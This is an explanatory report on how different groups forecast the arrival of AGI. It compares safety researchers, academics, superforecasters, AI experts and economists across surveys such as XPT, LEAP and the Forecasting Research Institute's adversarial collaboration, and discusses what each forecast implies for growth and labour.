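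About ten safety researchers took part, but probably only seven rated the statements, since each of the group's nine published averages is a multiple of one seventh. With so few people, the standard error of each average is around half a point. The group's averages differ from the academics' by more than twice that, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the differences, but the true differences could easily be 50% smaller or larger. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, where Field carried out the project, and may have influenced each other's views.

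### Older comparisons

Müller and Bostrom surveyed separate groups in 2012 and 2013. One was 72 people who had attended a conference on AGI in Oxford or its companion event on AGI's impacts, and another was 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers. The conference group's median date for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2040, and the highly cited researchers' was 2050.

The ten-year gap is in the expected direction but may not be reliable. The groups' 10% dates were only two years apart (2022 and 2024), and their 90% dates five years apart (2065 and 2070). People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so changing a few of the 29 answers could move the median by a decade. About two-thirds of the conference attendees replied, compared with 29% of the highly cited researchers, so nonresponse could have affected the two medians differently. Many of the attendees were trying to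 build AGI rather than make it safe, so the comparison is better evidence that people who choose to work on AGI expect it early than that safety researchers do.

AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion in 2015 from a collection of public predictions. People who worked on AGI expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years, and the least optimistic by at least sixty. AI Impacts also estimated that any tendency for people who expect AGI soon to publish dates more often makes the median public prediction less than a decade earlier. These figures are rough because the predictions used many different definitions, but they give some reason for caution about the safety community's best-known forecasts.

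### Cotra's and Karnofsky's dates

Two of the most cited forecasts from people linked to AI safety came from colleagues at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the field. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her 50% date to 2040, from the 2050 she had given two years earlier. The 50% date for HLMI in the 2022 ESPAI was 2060, the same as Karnofsky's and 20 years later than Cotra's. The apparent gap between the safety community and other AI researchers therefore depends on whose forecast is taken to represent the safety community.

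Neither comparison is sound, partly because transformative AI and HLMI are different milestones. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It could arrive long before HLMI if machines took over scientific research while people still did manual work such as plumbing. It could also arrive after HLMI, because HLMI requires only that machines be able to do the work, and they would have to be widely used to change the world that much. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between the published dates.

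The other problem is that two people's forecasts can't show what a typical safety researcher believed in 2022. Cotra and Karnofsky are well known because they wrote about their forecasts at length, and the forecasts are not independent, since Karnofsky drew heavily on a model Cotra published in 2020. Their dates do show that prominent people in the same office, with access to the same analysis, could be decades apart.

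### Timing and danger

People worried about AI could expect AGI at the same time as everyone else and simply think it more dangerous. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why, with 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the exercise.

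The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had taken part in the XPT tournament and put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls with members of the other group every two weeks. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the danger. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

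| Question | Concerned group's median | Sceptical group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 20% | 0.12% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The concerned group gave it an 88% chance of existing by 2100 and the sceptics gave it 90%, so their views on whether it will arrive this century explain almost none of their disagreement about catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, the concerned group's estimates imply a risk of about 23% once such AI exists (20% ÷ 88%), and the sceptics' estimates imply a risk of about 0.13% (0.12% ÷ 90%).

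The groups may have had different timelines despite their similar answers of 88% and 90%. Someone who expects powerful AI around 2035 and someone who expects it around 2080 could both give it a 90% chance by 2100. Participants apparently never gave a 50% date for powerful AI, which would have been the most useful number for comparing their timelines. The growth forecasts suggest that the concerned group expected AI's effects much sooner, since its lowest answer (15%) was higher than the sceptics' highest (11.2%). But a sceptic may doubt that any technology could make the world economy grow that fast, whenever it arrives.

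The largest difference in dates, 405 years, was in the year by which participants expected AI to dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The sceptics' median, 2450, is one person's date, the sixth of 11 answers, and three of the sceptics said "never". The size of the gap is therefore unreliable, but the sceptics clearly expected a long delay between powerful AI and a world that AI controls.

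The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. Even if AI could do 95% of cognitive work, the remaining tasks might be important and hard to automate, as the last few problems with self-driving cars have been. AI would need robots to gain control of physical resources, and robotics could lag behind. Companies and governments might also hold back from deploying AI. The median sceptic saw a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. The concerned group thought that human-level AI would speed up AI research and quickly lead to far more capable AI, which could act through computer systems or people without waiting for robots.

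Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups were closer on whether AI will eventually do great harm than on when. They asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave such outcomes a 40% chance and the sceptics gave them 30%. The concerned group placed most of the risk before 2100 (35%), with 3% between 2100 and 2200 and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics' estimates rose over the same three periods, from 7.6% to 12% to 20%.

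Sceptics sometimes expected a particular ability earlier than worried participants did. Participants estimated the chance that a robot would be able to assemble a detailed model car from ordinary instructions by 2030. In the study's example pair, the sceptic said 75% and the concerned participant said 33%. The sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 1.1% whether or not the robot succeeded.

The study can't measure the gap in timelines between safety researchers and the rest of the field, because the organisers picked the people most and least worried about AI. If people who think AI is dangerous also tend to expect AGI early, this selection will exaggerate the difference in timelines too. A random sample of AI researchers would include many people with views in between.

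### Which comes first

If safety researchers do expect AGI sooner, self-selection could be the reason, as with laboratory staff. Preventing disasters from AGI seems more urgent to someone who expects it in ten years than to someone who expects it in a century. Working on safety may also change researchers' estimates, through what they learn about AI or through pressure to agree with colleagues.

Self-selection can create a large gap without anyone changing their mind. If people who expect AGI early are k times as likely as others to join a group, then

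odds of an early date within the group = k × odds of an early date among all AI researchers

At the 2026 meeting, 73% of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2035, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. If a tenth of all AI researchers would say the same (odds of 1 to 9), k would have to be about 24 for selection to explain the whole difference. If a fifth would (1 to 4), k would have to be about 11. Both values would be large for career choice alone, but k also covers later selection, including who becomes a leader in the field and who gets invited. These effects multiply, so people who were three times as likely to enter the field, twice as likely to rise in it and twice as likely to be invited would be 12 times as likely to attend.

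The best evidence on whether safety arguments change minds comes from an experiment within Field's survey. A computer randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AGI is only a few years away. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention AGI. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading, and none of the warnings had a significant effect on their ratings. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading is a poor test of how years in a job affect someone's views.

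The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent much longer with safety arguments. They read Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century in history, and most attended three question sessions with people who work on AI risk. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This is some evidence against the idea that anyone who spends enough time with safety arguments will come to accept them. But these participants were unusually hard to persuade, because the organisers had chosen people whose estimates were below 1% in a tournament built around debate. The study also tracked their views on danger, and a person can come to expect AGI twenty years sooner without thinking it more dangerous.

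Other results from the same study suggest that colleagues' opinions do matter. One proposed crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant would cut her estimate from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat such a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than just follow the group. Either way, a community whose members learn this much from each other could share early dates even if few of them had worked the dates out independently.

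A separate factor could also cause both the early dates and the choice of career. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. A person who trusts long arguments may accept one for early AGI and another for its dangers, without either belief leading to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some early reviewers suspected the groups also differed in personality, with the concerned group more open to new experience, but the study did not test this.

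Field also found that people who knew more about safety concepts were more worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. The correlation between familiarity and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the same correlation would appear if people who were already worried sought out the research.

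To separate these explanations, researchers need the dates people gave before entering the field. AI safety fellowships could collect these cheaply by asking every applicant the HLMI question, then asking both accepted and rejected applicants again one and two years later. If early dates draw people in, applicants should already give earlier dates than other students on their courses, and the two groups' dates should remain similar afterwards. The groups' dates should diverge if the work itself changes people's estimates. A fellowship would get the clearest answer by choosing at random among its borderline candidates, so that those it accepted were no keener or better informed than those it rejected.

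The follow-up would also have to include people who leave the field, because a safety researcher who decides that AGI is fifty years away may move to a more pressing problem.

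## Do superforecasters give later dates than AI experts?

In 2022, superforecasters gave later dates than AI experts. The superforecasters among Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics were selected for their doubts, but XPT, the larger tournament they came from, showed the same tendency. Its median superforecaster expected advanced AI 14 years later than its median expert. In spring 2026, superforecasters on another panel expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. The tournament and the panel used different questions and chose their experts differently, so opinions may have changed less than the dates suggest.

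### The 2022 tournament

The XPT had 169 participants and ran for four months, ending on 31 October 2022. Participants first forecast alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate groups, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert one. Participants could revise their forecasts during the tournament.

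Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward the forecasters, so for long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict their peers' forecasts and are rewarded for the accuracy of those predictions. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. These incentives discourage careless answers, but reciprocal scoring gives participants some reason to move their own forecasts towards what they think the group believes.

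Participants answered two questions about timing. One was the date of "advanced AI", meaning a single, publicly known system that could do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to expose it as a machine
- answer questions well across many fields
- do well on programming problems of the kind used in job interviews
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less

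The other question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. Naming a judge, which is unusual in forecasting, means the organisers don't have to write a definition that technology might make obsolete, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology. Bostrom would be 127 at the end of 2100. Most superforecasters still gave that date a high probability, so they presumably treated him as a stand-in for any well-informed judge.

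The medians below come from Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
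| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

The Bostrom question has no 50% date, but linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 figures gives about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts. The 21-year difference is rough because the interpolation spans 50 years. Superforecasters also gave a later date for advanced AI, by 14 years.

Both gaps are based on small samples. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered the advanced AI question, and only nine of those experts specialised in AI. Five of the experts who answered the Bostrom question were AI specialists.

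In a survey after the tournament, with many more respondents, 78 superforecasters and 59 experts gave their probability of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or an equally profound transformation. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023. The superforecasters' median was 13% and the experts' was 25%. Their median probabilities that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070 were 3.8% and 16%. Superforecasters expected less change, or expected it later, than experts did on all four measures.

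The probabilities in these forecasts are much less trustworthy than the order of the two groups. Interpolating the superforecasters' Bostrom forecasts gives about a 42% chance of AGI by 2070, three times what they said when asked directly a few weeks later. The definitions differ, and the survey offered no rewards for accuracy, but some answers were also inconsistent. The experts' median chance of the growth spurt was 16% by 2070 but 10% by 2100. If every expert had been consistent, the median for 2100 could not have been lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Hadshar also found that 61% of experts agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, yet only 36% had given it at least an even chance by 2070.

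### Why the superforecasters expected it later

Each team summarized its arguments. One team traced its disagreement to how much history people looked at. Members who gave early dates extended the trend of the previous year or two, when language models had improved quickly, while those who gave late dates looked back over about 75 years of AI research and its many failed predictions. Other teams argued over whether larger models would be enough or AGI needed new ideas.

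Some of the doubts were about the question itself. One team pointed out that probably nobody would try to build a system with exactly those four abilities, so they might first appear together in a much more capable system. Another noted that researchers might lose interest in Montezuma's Revenge and train on a different game. A forecaster with such doubts could give a late date for "advanced AI" and still expect AI to transform the economy before then.

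The summaries combine views from whole teams, so they don't show which arguments persuaded superforecasters in particular. The groups' forecasts of spending and technical progress are more revealing. In a companion post, Hadshar put these forecasts into the Direct Approach, a model by the research organisation Epoch AI that estimates when developers will have enough computing power to train transformative AI. The model gave a median of 2065 with superforecasters' inputs and 2052 with experts'. That 13-year difference is close to the gap between the two groups' dates for advanced AI.

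The most influential input was the yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs. Superforecasters expected 6.4% to 11%, experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%, and Epoch's range, extrapolated from past trends, was 34% to 91%. Over ten years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 2.8, growth of 19.5% by about 6, and growth of 34% by almost 19. With Epoch's inputs, the model's median was 2036. A good part of the disagreement could therefore have been about how much companies would spend on AI, which AI researchers have no obvious advantage in predicting.

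Both groups gave transformative AI a lower probability than the model calculated from their inputs. The superforecasters' inputs produced a 53% chance by 2070, but their own answer in the survey was below 4%. For experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The survey defined transformative AI by economic growth, so participants could expect the computing power to arrive but doubt that the growth would follow.

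### What four months of debate changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that debate did not materially change either group's views on the danger of AI, despite the rewards for sharing good arguments. They find this hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence impartially. It is easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

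Superforecasters' timing forecasts converged during the tournament. The standard deviation fell by 38% for their dates for advanced AI and by 42% for their Bostrom forecasts. The AI experts' forecasts diverged, with standard deviations rising by 35% and 207% respectively. These changes don't measure the gap between the two groups' medians, which was still 14 years at the end. Reciprocal scoring may have helped the superforecasters converge, since it rewarded each of them for predicting the others' forecasts.

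One person could have caused the 207% increase. Suppose five AI experts give probabilities of 40%, 45%, 46%, 50% and 55% for AGI by 2050. If the last one changes her answer to 85%, the standard deviation more than triples, while the median stays at 46%.

### Skilled forecasters with early dates

Skilled forecasters don't always give late dates. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong results in earlier competitions, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Linear interpolation between the first two figures gives a 50% chance by around 2042. The team defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who had access to experts on various topics. Less than three months earlier, XPT's superforecasters had given 2060 for a milestone that also included a Turing test. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts,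 which may explain some of the 18-year difference.

It cannot explain the dates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. On the day XPT ended, Metaculus users gave 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. Hadshar judged XPT's criteria harder to meet than those for weak AGI and easier than those for strong AGI. This suggests that Metaculus users would have put XPT's milestone between those years, at least two decades before the superforecasters did.

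People who forecast AI on Metaculus or join a team that publishes AI timelines choose to do so. The late dates of XPT's superforecasters, who qualified mostly on geopolitical questions, may reflect unfamiliarity with AI or a general expectation of slow change rather than good judgement. Forecasters who specialise in global risks tend to give early dates. In the first half of 2026, Sentinel, a forecasting team that tracks possible catastrophes, estimated that AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task would arrive in 2039. This estimate assumes no deliberate slowdown or catastrophe, so it should be earlier than an unconditional one.

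### The 2026 panel

In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The disputed AGI question in LEAP's first report did not include a probability estimate.

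Both years assume that AGI arrives this century, so the unconditional 50% dates are later. For a person whose forecast matched the experts' medians, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and their 75% for 2065, so linear interpolation gives

2050 + (62.5 − 50)/(75 − 50) × 15 = 2057.5

The true figure could differ by several years. The conditional forecast took 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 years from 50% to 75%. Because the rise was slowing, a smooth curve through those points would probably reach 62.5% a little before 2057.

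Combining medians from separate questions creates a larger uncertainty, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year. Suppose three experts give AGI before 2100 a chance of 60%, 80% and 99%, and give conditional years of 2040, 2050 and 2060. If the most doubtful expert also gives the latest year, the median of their unconditional dates is the middle expert's, about 2057. But the most doubtful expert could instead give 2040, perhaps because she thinks AGI will come soon or not at all. Her overall chance would reach 50% only when her conditional chance reached 83%, in about 2060 if her curve had a similar shape. The most confident expert's date would also be about 2060, and so would the median. We would need each expert's answers to both questions to know which case applies.

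If the superforecasters' quartiles were also three years earlier than the experts', their unconditional date would be around 2054. A three-year difference could easily be chance. With about 60 superforecasters and 280 experts answering, and a standard deviation of 15 years in individual dates, the margin of error on the difference between the medians would be around five years either way.

The groups also forecast a milestone that is much nearer and easier to check. METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the wave opened, the record was 1.5 hours.

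| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| First model to manage 8-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

All three groups expected the record to double, or slightly more than double, in about eight months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours between autumn and the end of 2027. Superforecasters allowed for a small slowdown, experts for a delay of more than two years, and the public for a delay of about ten years. The groups had almost the same expectations for 2026 but disagreed about how long the trend would last. The end-of-year forecasts soon looked cautious, because the Mythos preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

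The public does not always give the latest date. In the late 2025 wave, panelists predicted when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The public said 2031, experts 2032 and superforecasters 2033. A tiny, very valuable company may be easier for the public to imagine than progress on software tasks, which takes some knowledge of benchmarks to measure.

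### Has the order reversed?

On LEAP's two questions about AI capabilities in Wave 8, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts. Other recent questions give a more mixed picture.

| When | Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Date of advanced AI (XPT) | 2046 | 2060 |
| 2025 | Threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029 (METR) | 20% | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | Average impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-level scale (LEAP) | 7.86 | 7.50 |
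| Late 2025 | Three tiny companies worth $10 billion each (LEAP) | 2032 | 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | Average impact of AI by 2040, same people (LEAP) | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks (LEAP) | 2030 | 2028 |
| Spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (LEAP) | 2050 | 2047 |
| May–June 2026 | AI-driven event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion, by 2050 (LEAP) | 62% | 70% |

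The impact question is the best evidence of change, because the same 264 people answered it in both waves. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Each person divided 100% probability among the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each forecast's average level.

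The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, narrowing the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 as the most likely outcome in the first wave and level 8 nine months later. The public's average rose by only 0.07, to 7.25. Averaging the levels assumes that the step from credit cards to electricity equals the step from electricity to agriculture, which is hard to defend, but the full distributions also show the two groups close together. In spring 2026, experts gave the top three levels a combined probability of 70%, and superforecasters gave them 65.5%.

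On the one question that LEAP repeated, superforecasters' forecasts had therefore moved closer to the experts' but had not passed them. A person can expect AGI slightly earlier than someone else and still expect it to matter slightly less by 2040, so the results don't conflict, but they make it unwise to treat a three-year difference as a general reversal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the wave of November and December 2025, the two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions. Where they differed, experts tended to predict more progress. By the summer of 2026, superforecasters gave the higher median for a major harm caused by AI, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, though that forecast doesn't measure how fast they expect AI to progress.

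The experts also differed, as XPT used specialists in threats to humanity and LEAP used a broader panel. The experts' dates moved from 2046 in XPT to 2050 in LEAP. Different people and a different milestone explain this change better than growing scepticism does, because the LEAP experts who answered the impact question twice became less sceptical. If XPT's experts had been on LEAP's panel, superforecasters might still have given later dates than the experts.

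The makeup of the superforecaster group probably changed less, so their shift from 2060 to 2047 is more likely to include a real change of mind. LEAP's AGI also looks harder to achieve than XPT's advanced AI, which would make the LEAP date later. But the LEAP date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which makes it earlier. Without that condition, the date is roughly 2054, still six years earlier than the XPT date.

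The 2022 gap between superforecasters and the kind of experts LEAP recruits seems to have largely closed. The evidence that superforecasters now give earlier dates than these experts would be stronger if superforecasters did so again in a later wave, on the same question and by more than sampling error. Asking LEAP's panel the old XPT questions, word for word, would also help.

### Speed and consequences

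A 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that experts in AI forecasting still disagreed with superforecasters. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would advance as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

They measured progress by effective compute, which combines more computing power and better algorithms. It is how many times more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one while still using the older algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

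The experts' median chance of a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Either the experts already expected AI to reach that level, or they thought progress could accelerate without it. The superforecasters apparently thought AI was much less likely to reach that level in time.

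The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. They gave probabilities for four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean AGI, and thought AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hold those effects back, as the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study had.

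With groups of eight and ten, one or two people can change a median a lot. METR also chose the experts for their experience in machine learning or in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science, so it warns against treating them as typical. They may be more like the XPT participants who worried about AI than like LEAP's professors. The study is more useful for showing how two people could expect AGI at the same time but disagree completely about the decade after it.

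### Who has been more accurate?

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI until it arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill in forecasting should count for more. It cites Armstrong and Sotala's (2015) analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier, failed predictions. Shorter-term forecasts can offer some guidance if accuracy over a few years is some indication of accuracy over decades.

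By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 XPT questions were known. One was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also gives the probabilities each group assigned to the scores AI reached on three tests.

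| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were less wrong. Rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so they are not independent tests. Anyone who failed to foresee that improvement would have done badly on every one.

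On climate technology, however, experts were less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts had expected more than superforecasters from both AI and green technology, so their better AI forecasts could come partly from a general tendency to expect a lot from the technology they study.

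Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between XPT's best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. Individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

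The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of various existential risks were also all close to zero. XPT's next large set of results is due in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. If he has, the AI experts' 9% will look much better than the superforecasters' 1%, although a single outcome that both groups considered unlikely can't establish who is the better forecaster.

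LEAP's experts have also been too cautious about benchmarks. In late 2025 their median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though a commenter pointed out that this meant solving only five of 15 problems, which makes the score less impressive. A quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, so many people can expect rapid progress even when the median forecast is low.

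Epoch AI compared people by timeline instead of profession. It analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, forecast AI progress during 2025. Participants also gave a date for HLMI, as ESPAI defines it. On forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research, those who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged a score of −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference was tiny, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.39).

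This compared people with short timelines to people with slightly longer ones. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so few people with dates like those of XPT's superforecasters took part. Most participants were early in their careers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. A fair test of long timelines would need many more people who expect HLMI after 2050.

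Even then, one year of benchmark scores might not separate them. People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but someone can expect high scores and still give a late date because she thinks tests are a poor guide to real work. The median participant predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. But the median prediction for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

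## Do economists differ on timing or on economic effects?

Epoch AI's survey results suggest that forecasting AI's capabilities is a different task from forecasting its economic effects, and that people who agree about one can disagree about the other.

Two people can agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about its economic effects. Suppose Maria and Ben both expect AGI in 2035. Maria thinks companies will need decades to reorganise around it, as factories did with electric motors, and that building permits, clinical trials and power stations will still take years. She forecasts growth of 3% a year from 2035 to 2050. Ben thinks AI will found companies, run laboratories and design robots that build more robots, so he forecasts 12%. By 2050, the economy would be 1.6 times its 2035 size under Maria's forecast and 5.5 times under Ben's.

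A third forecaster, who doesn't expect AGI until 2090, might also predict growth of about 3%. Anyone who saw only the growth forecasts would group her with Maria, so readers can easily mistake an economist's doubts about AI's effects for a late timeline.

### What economists expect AI to do by 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) asked about AI capabilities and economic effects separately. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. It took eight hours on average, and respondents could revise forecasts that contradicted each other.

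Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios describing AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can review research literature as well as a capable doctoral student. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
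- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes research in months or days that would have taken years, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person, but nobody had to be using AI for it. The scenarios resemble the ones Bouchard criticised in LEAP, but here respondents gave the probability that an expert panel would judge each scenario the best match, rather than predicting each scenario's share of the panel's votes.

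| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| US public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These averages are almost the same for economists and AI experts. The two-point difference on the rapid scenario could easily be chance in groups of this size. Economists disagreed much more among themselves. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

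LEAP's panel answered a shortened version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 23% for people from AI companies and policy organisations and 15% for computer scientists. Economists therefore seem slow to expect advanced AI when compared with the industry and policy group, but not when compared with computer scientists.

None of this shows when economists expect AGI, because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two people could both give the rapid scenario a 14% chance, yet one might think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2038 and the other by 2080.

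### What they expect to happen to growth and jobs

Respondents then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario. For 2025–29, every group's median overall forecast for US growth was 2.4% or 2.5% a year. Under the rapid-progress scenario, the medians rose to between 3.3% (economists) and 3.7% (AI experts and superforecasters). The groups' forecasts differed more for the middle of the century. The table gives medians for average annual growth in 2045–49 and for labor force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) in 2050.

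| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, if rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| US public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

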